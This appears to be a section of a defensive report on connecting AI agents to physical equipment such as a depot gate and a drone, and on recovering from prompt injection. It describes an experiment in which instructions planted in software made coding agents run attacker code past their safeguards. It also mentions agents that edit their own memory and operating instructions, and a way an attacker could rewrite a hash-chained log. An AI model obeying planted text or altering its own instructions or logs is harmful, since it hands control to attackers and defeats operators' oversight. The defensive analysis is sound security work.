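A supervised gate agent might satisfy the December principles but not the May guidance. All of this is advice, and CISA states that its principles impose no requirements. None of the four documents specifies an acceptable attack success rate or sample size, so whoever signs off the depot's system has to choose those numbers.

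Some practitioners think that such guidance ignores how old industrial systems are. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, quotes John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, who calls the recommendations in a recent industry report great advice that came 15 or 20 years late, because many of these systems can't easily be replaced or even separated from the network. His objection applies less to agents. A water company may have to keep a 30-year-old controller, but it doesn't have to connect a language model to that controller. If the controller executes any command it receives, that is a reason to leave the agent disconnected.

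### Three positions on connecting agents

Some researchers would not connect any agent that reads untrusted content to effectors. Others would connect it, but only through checks outside the model. A third group would rely mainly on better models, with monitoring to catch what the models miss.

AI Now argues for separation in its 2026 brief. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf used coding agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check untrusted software for flaws. Instructions planted in the software got an agent to run the attacker's code on the user's machine, and the agents' existing safeguards did not stop it. AI Now concludes that developers cannot fix the flaw within the model, and advises against using agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. More specifically, it recommends against any agent that reads untrusted data if one of these is also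 true:

- It can run arbitrary code.
- It has access to a security-critical environment.
- Its output goes into an automated process that doesn't clean its input.
- Its output informs decisions that are critical to security or safety.

It doesn't accept human approval as a remedy either, because people under time pressure tire of prompts and defer to the machine.

The best argument for this position is that no one can put a lasting upper limit on how often injection succeeds, and some physical harm is permanent. AI Now's experiment supports only part of its conclusion, however. The agents could run any command on a computer, so a successful injection gave the attacker a great deal. An agent that can only ask a separate controller to admit a listed lorry gives away much less. A ban also has to be compared with what happens now, and a tired guard can be fooled by forged papers too. (On the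 other hand, an attacker can't practise on a private copy of the guard.)

External gates limit the damage even when the model is completely fooled. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same injection may do little harm through a tightly restricted agent but a lot through one with broad access. If the depot's gate controller checks each request against the order records, a hijacked agent can open the gate only for a lorry that is due, though perhaps at a bad moment. AuthGuard-R's results and Hossen's server test support this approach.

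This approach works only if someone can write down in advance what is allowed, and if there is a trustworthy record to check against. It also reduces the number of tasks the system completes, as CaMeL's results on maintenance tasks showed. Most importantly, it does nothing for a system that only gives advice. AI Now's fourth condition covers that case, so AI Now's argument is strongest for military planning software.

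People who would rely on better models point to jobs that no list of rules can cover. A robot that clears up after a storm will meet situations its operator did not foresee, and strict rules would leave it unable to act. Attack success rates against the best models have also fallen a long way in a year. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop such models, thinks that fixed controls alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness, and suggests adding classifiers that look for attacks. It does not argue for dropping the fixed controls, and it says that security should not rely on detection alone.

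Monitoring suits slow processes, such as filling a large tank, where someone can act between the warning and the harm. The Forum doubts that people can review every output when many agents work in parallel. It also worries that approvals users click through create an "illusion of oversight".

Much of the disagreement goes away when the question is about one effector instead of agents in general. The answer then depends on whether a mistake can be reversed and whether ordinary software can tell a legitimate action from an illegitimate one. A robot that sorts plastic fruit makes reversible mistakes, so a good model with monitoring is enough. The depot's order records identify the lorries, so its gate can be connected through a controller that checks those records. The drone is harder because no record shows when a patrol is needed, and the depot gains little by letting the agent launch it when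 the officer can do so by pressing a button. For a weapon, a mistake is permanent and the decision to fire depends on contested facts, so separation is the only one of the three positions that the evidence supports.

### Preparing for a successful injection

A stop control has to be somewhere the agent can't interfere with it, such as the key switch on the gate motor rather than a stop button on the agent's own screen. Each machine needs its own safe state. The gate can stay closed as long as a guard can open it by hand for a fire engine, while the drone needs a separate radio link that can order it to land. Staff should practise using these controls and record how long it takes.

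After stopping the machine, the depot has to revoke the agent's credentials at the gate controller and the drone, because anyone who copied them could keep using them. It has to stop scheduled work too, since the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested ran every 30 minutes by default to look for things to do. Those agents could also edit their own memory and operating instructions, so restarting one could restart the attack. Staff therefore need copies of both from before the planted text arrived.

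To find out when an injected instruction arrived, investigators need logs that preserve provenance, as Surapani and colleagues recommend, and that include the full prompt. CISA advises giving the AI system its own identity in the logs, distinct from any person or ordinary machine. Otherwise, investigators can't tell whether the agent or the duty officer opened a gate.

AuthGuard-R has a way to detect changes an attacker makes to the logs. Each record includes a hash of the record before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. An attacker could get around this by rewriting the whole chain from the altered entry onwards, so the system also keeps a copy of the latest hash somewhere the attacker can't reach. Entries made since the last copy remain exposed, so the depot should save one every few minutes.

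The work then has to continue without the agent. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey in which the training organisation SANS asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could run safely by hand, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours. Only 15 per cent said they were fully capable, 34 per cent said partially, and 40 per cent did not know. In a separate survey of security executives, everyone who answered expected production to continue if an attacker fully compromised the company's office IT.

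Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, cautions that the two surveys asked different questions, that SANS does not say how many executives responded, and that seven security vendors sponsored the work, so the gap in confidence may be smaller than it looks. But it is worrying that 40 per cent did not know, however the executives answered, and 16 per cent of organisations had never formally tested their recovery plans.

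Losing an agent is usually less serious than the situation SANS asked about, because a plant that disconnects its agent can often go back to its earlier conventional automation, provided nobody has removed it. The 15 per cent figure applies to the worse case, in which the attacker has moved from the agent into the control system and the operators can't trust either. Agents could also make that case harder to survive over time, because people who stop doing a job by hand forget how. CISA warns about this loss of skill, and 68 per cent of SANS's respondents already said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

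The depot can test whether it can manage without the agent by switching it off for 48 hours and letting the guards run the gate. They would need the day's order records on paper, or on a computer the agent can't change. The people who would do the work have to take part in the exercise. According to Zorz, only 58 per cent of the executives' incident drills required plant managers and frontline operators to attend, while 83 per cent required enterprise IT security.

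Before reconnecting the agent, the engineers should replay the attack in simulation, confirm that the repaired system blocks it, and try variations. They should also warn any other site that uses the same model and checks, since the same injected text would probably work there. If the logs don't show which input carried the text, the agent should stay disconnected, because the text could still be in its notes or in a document that it will read again.
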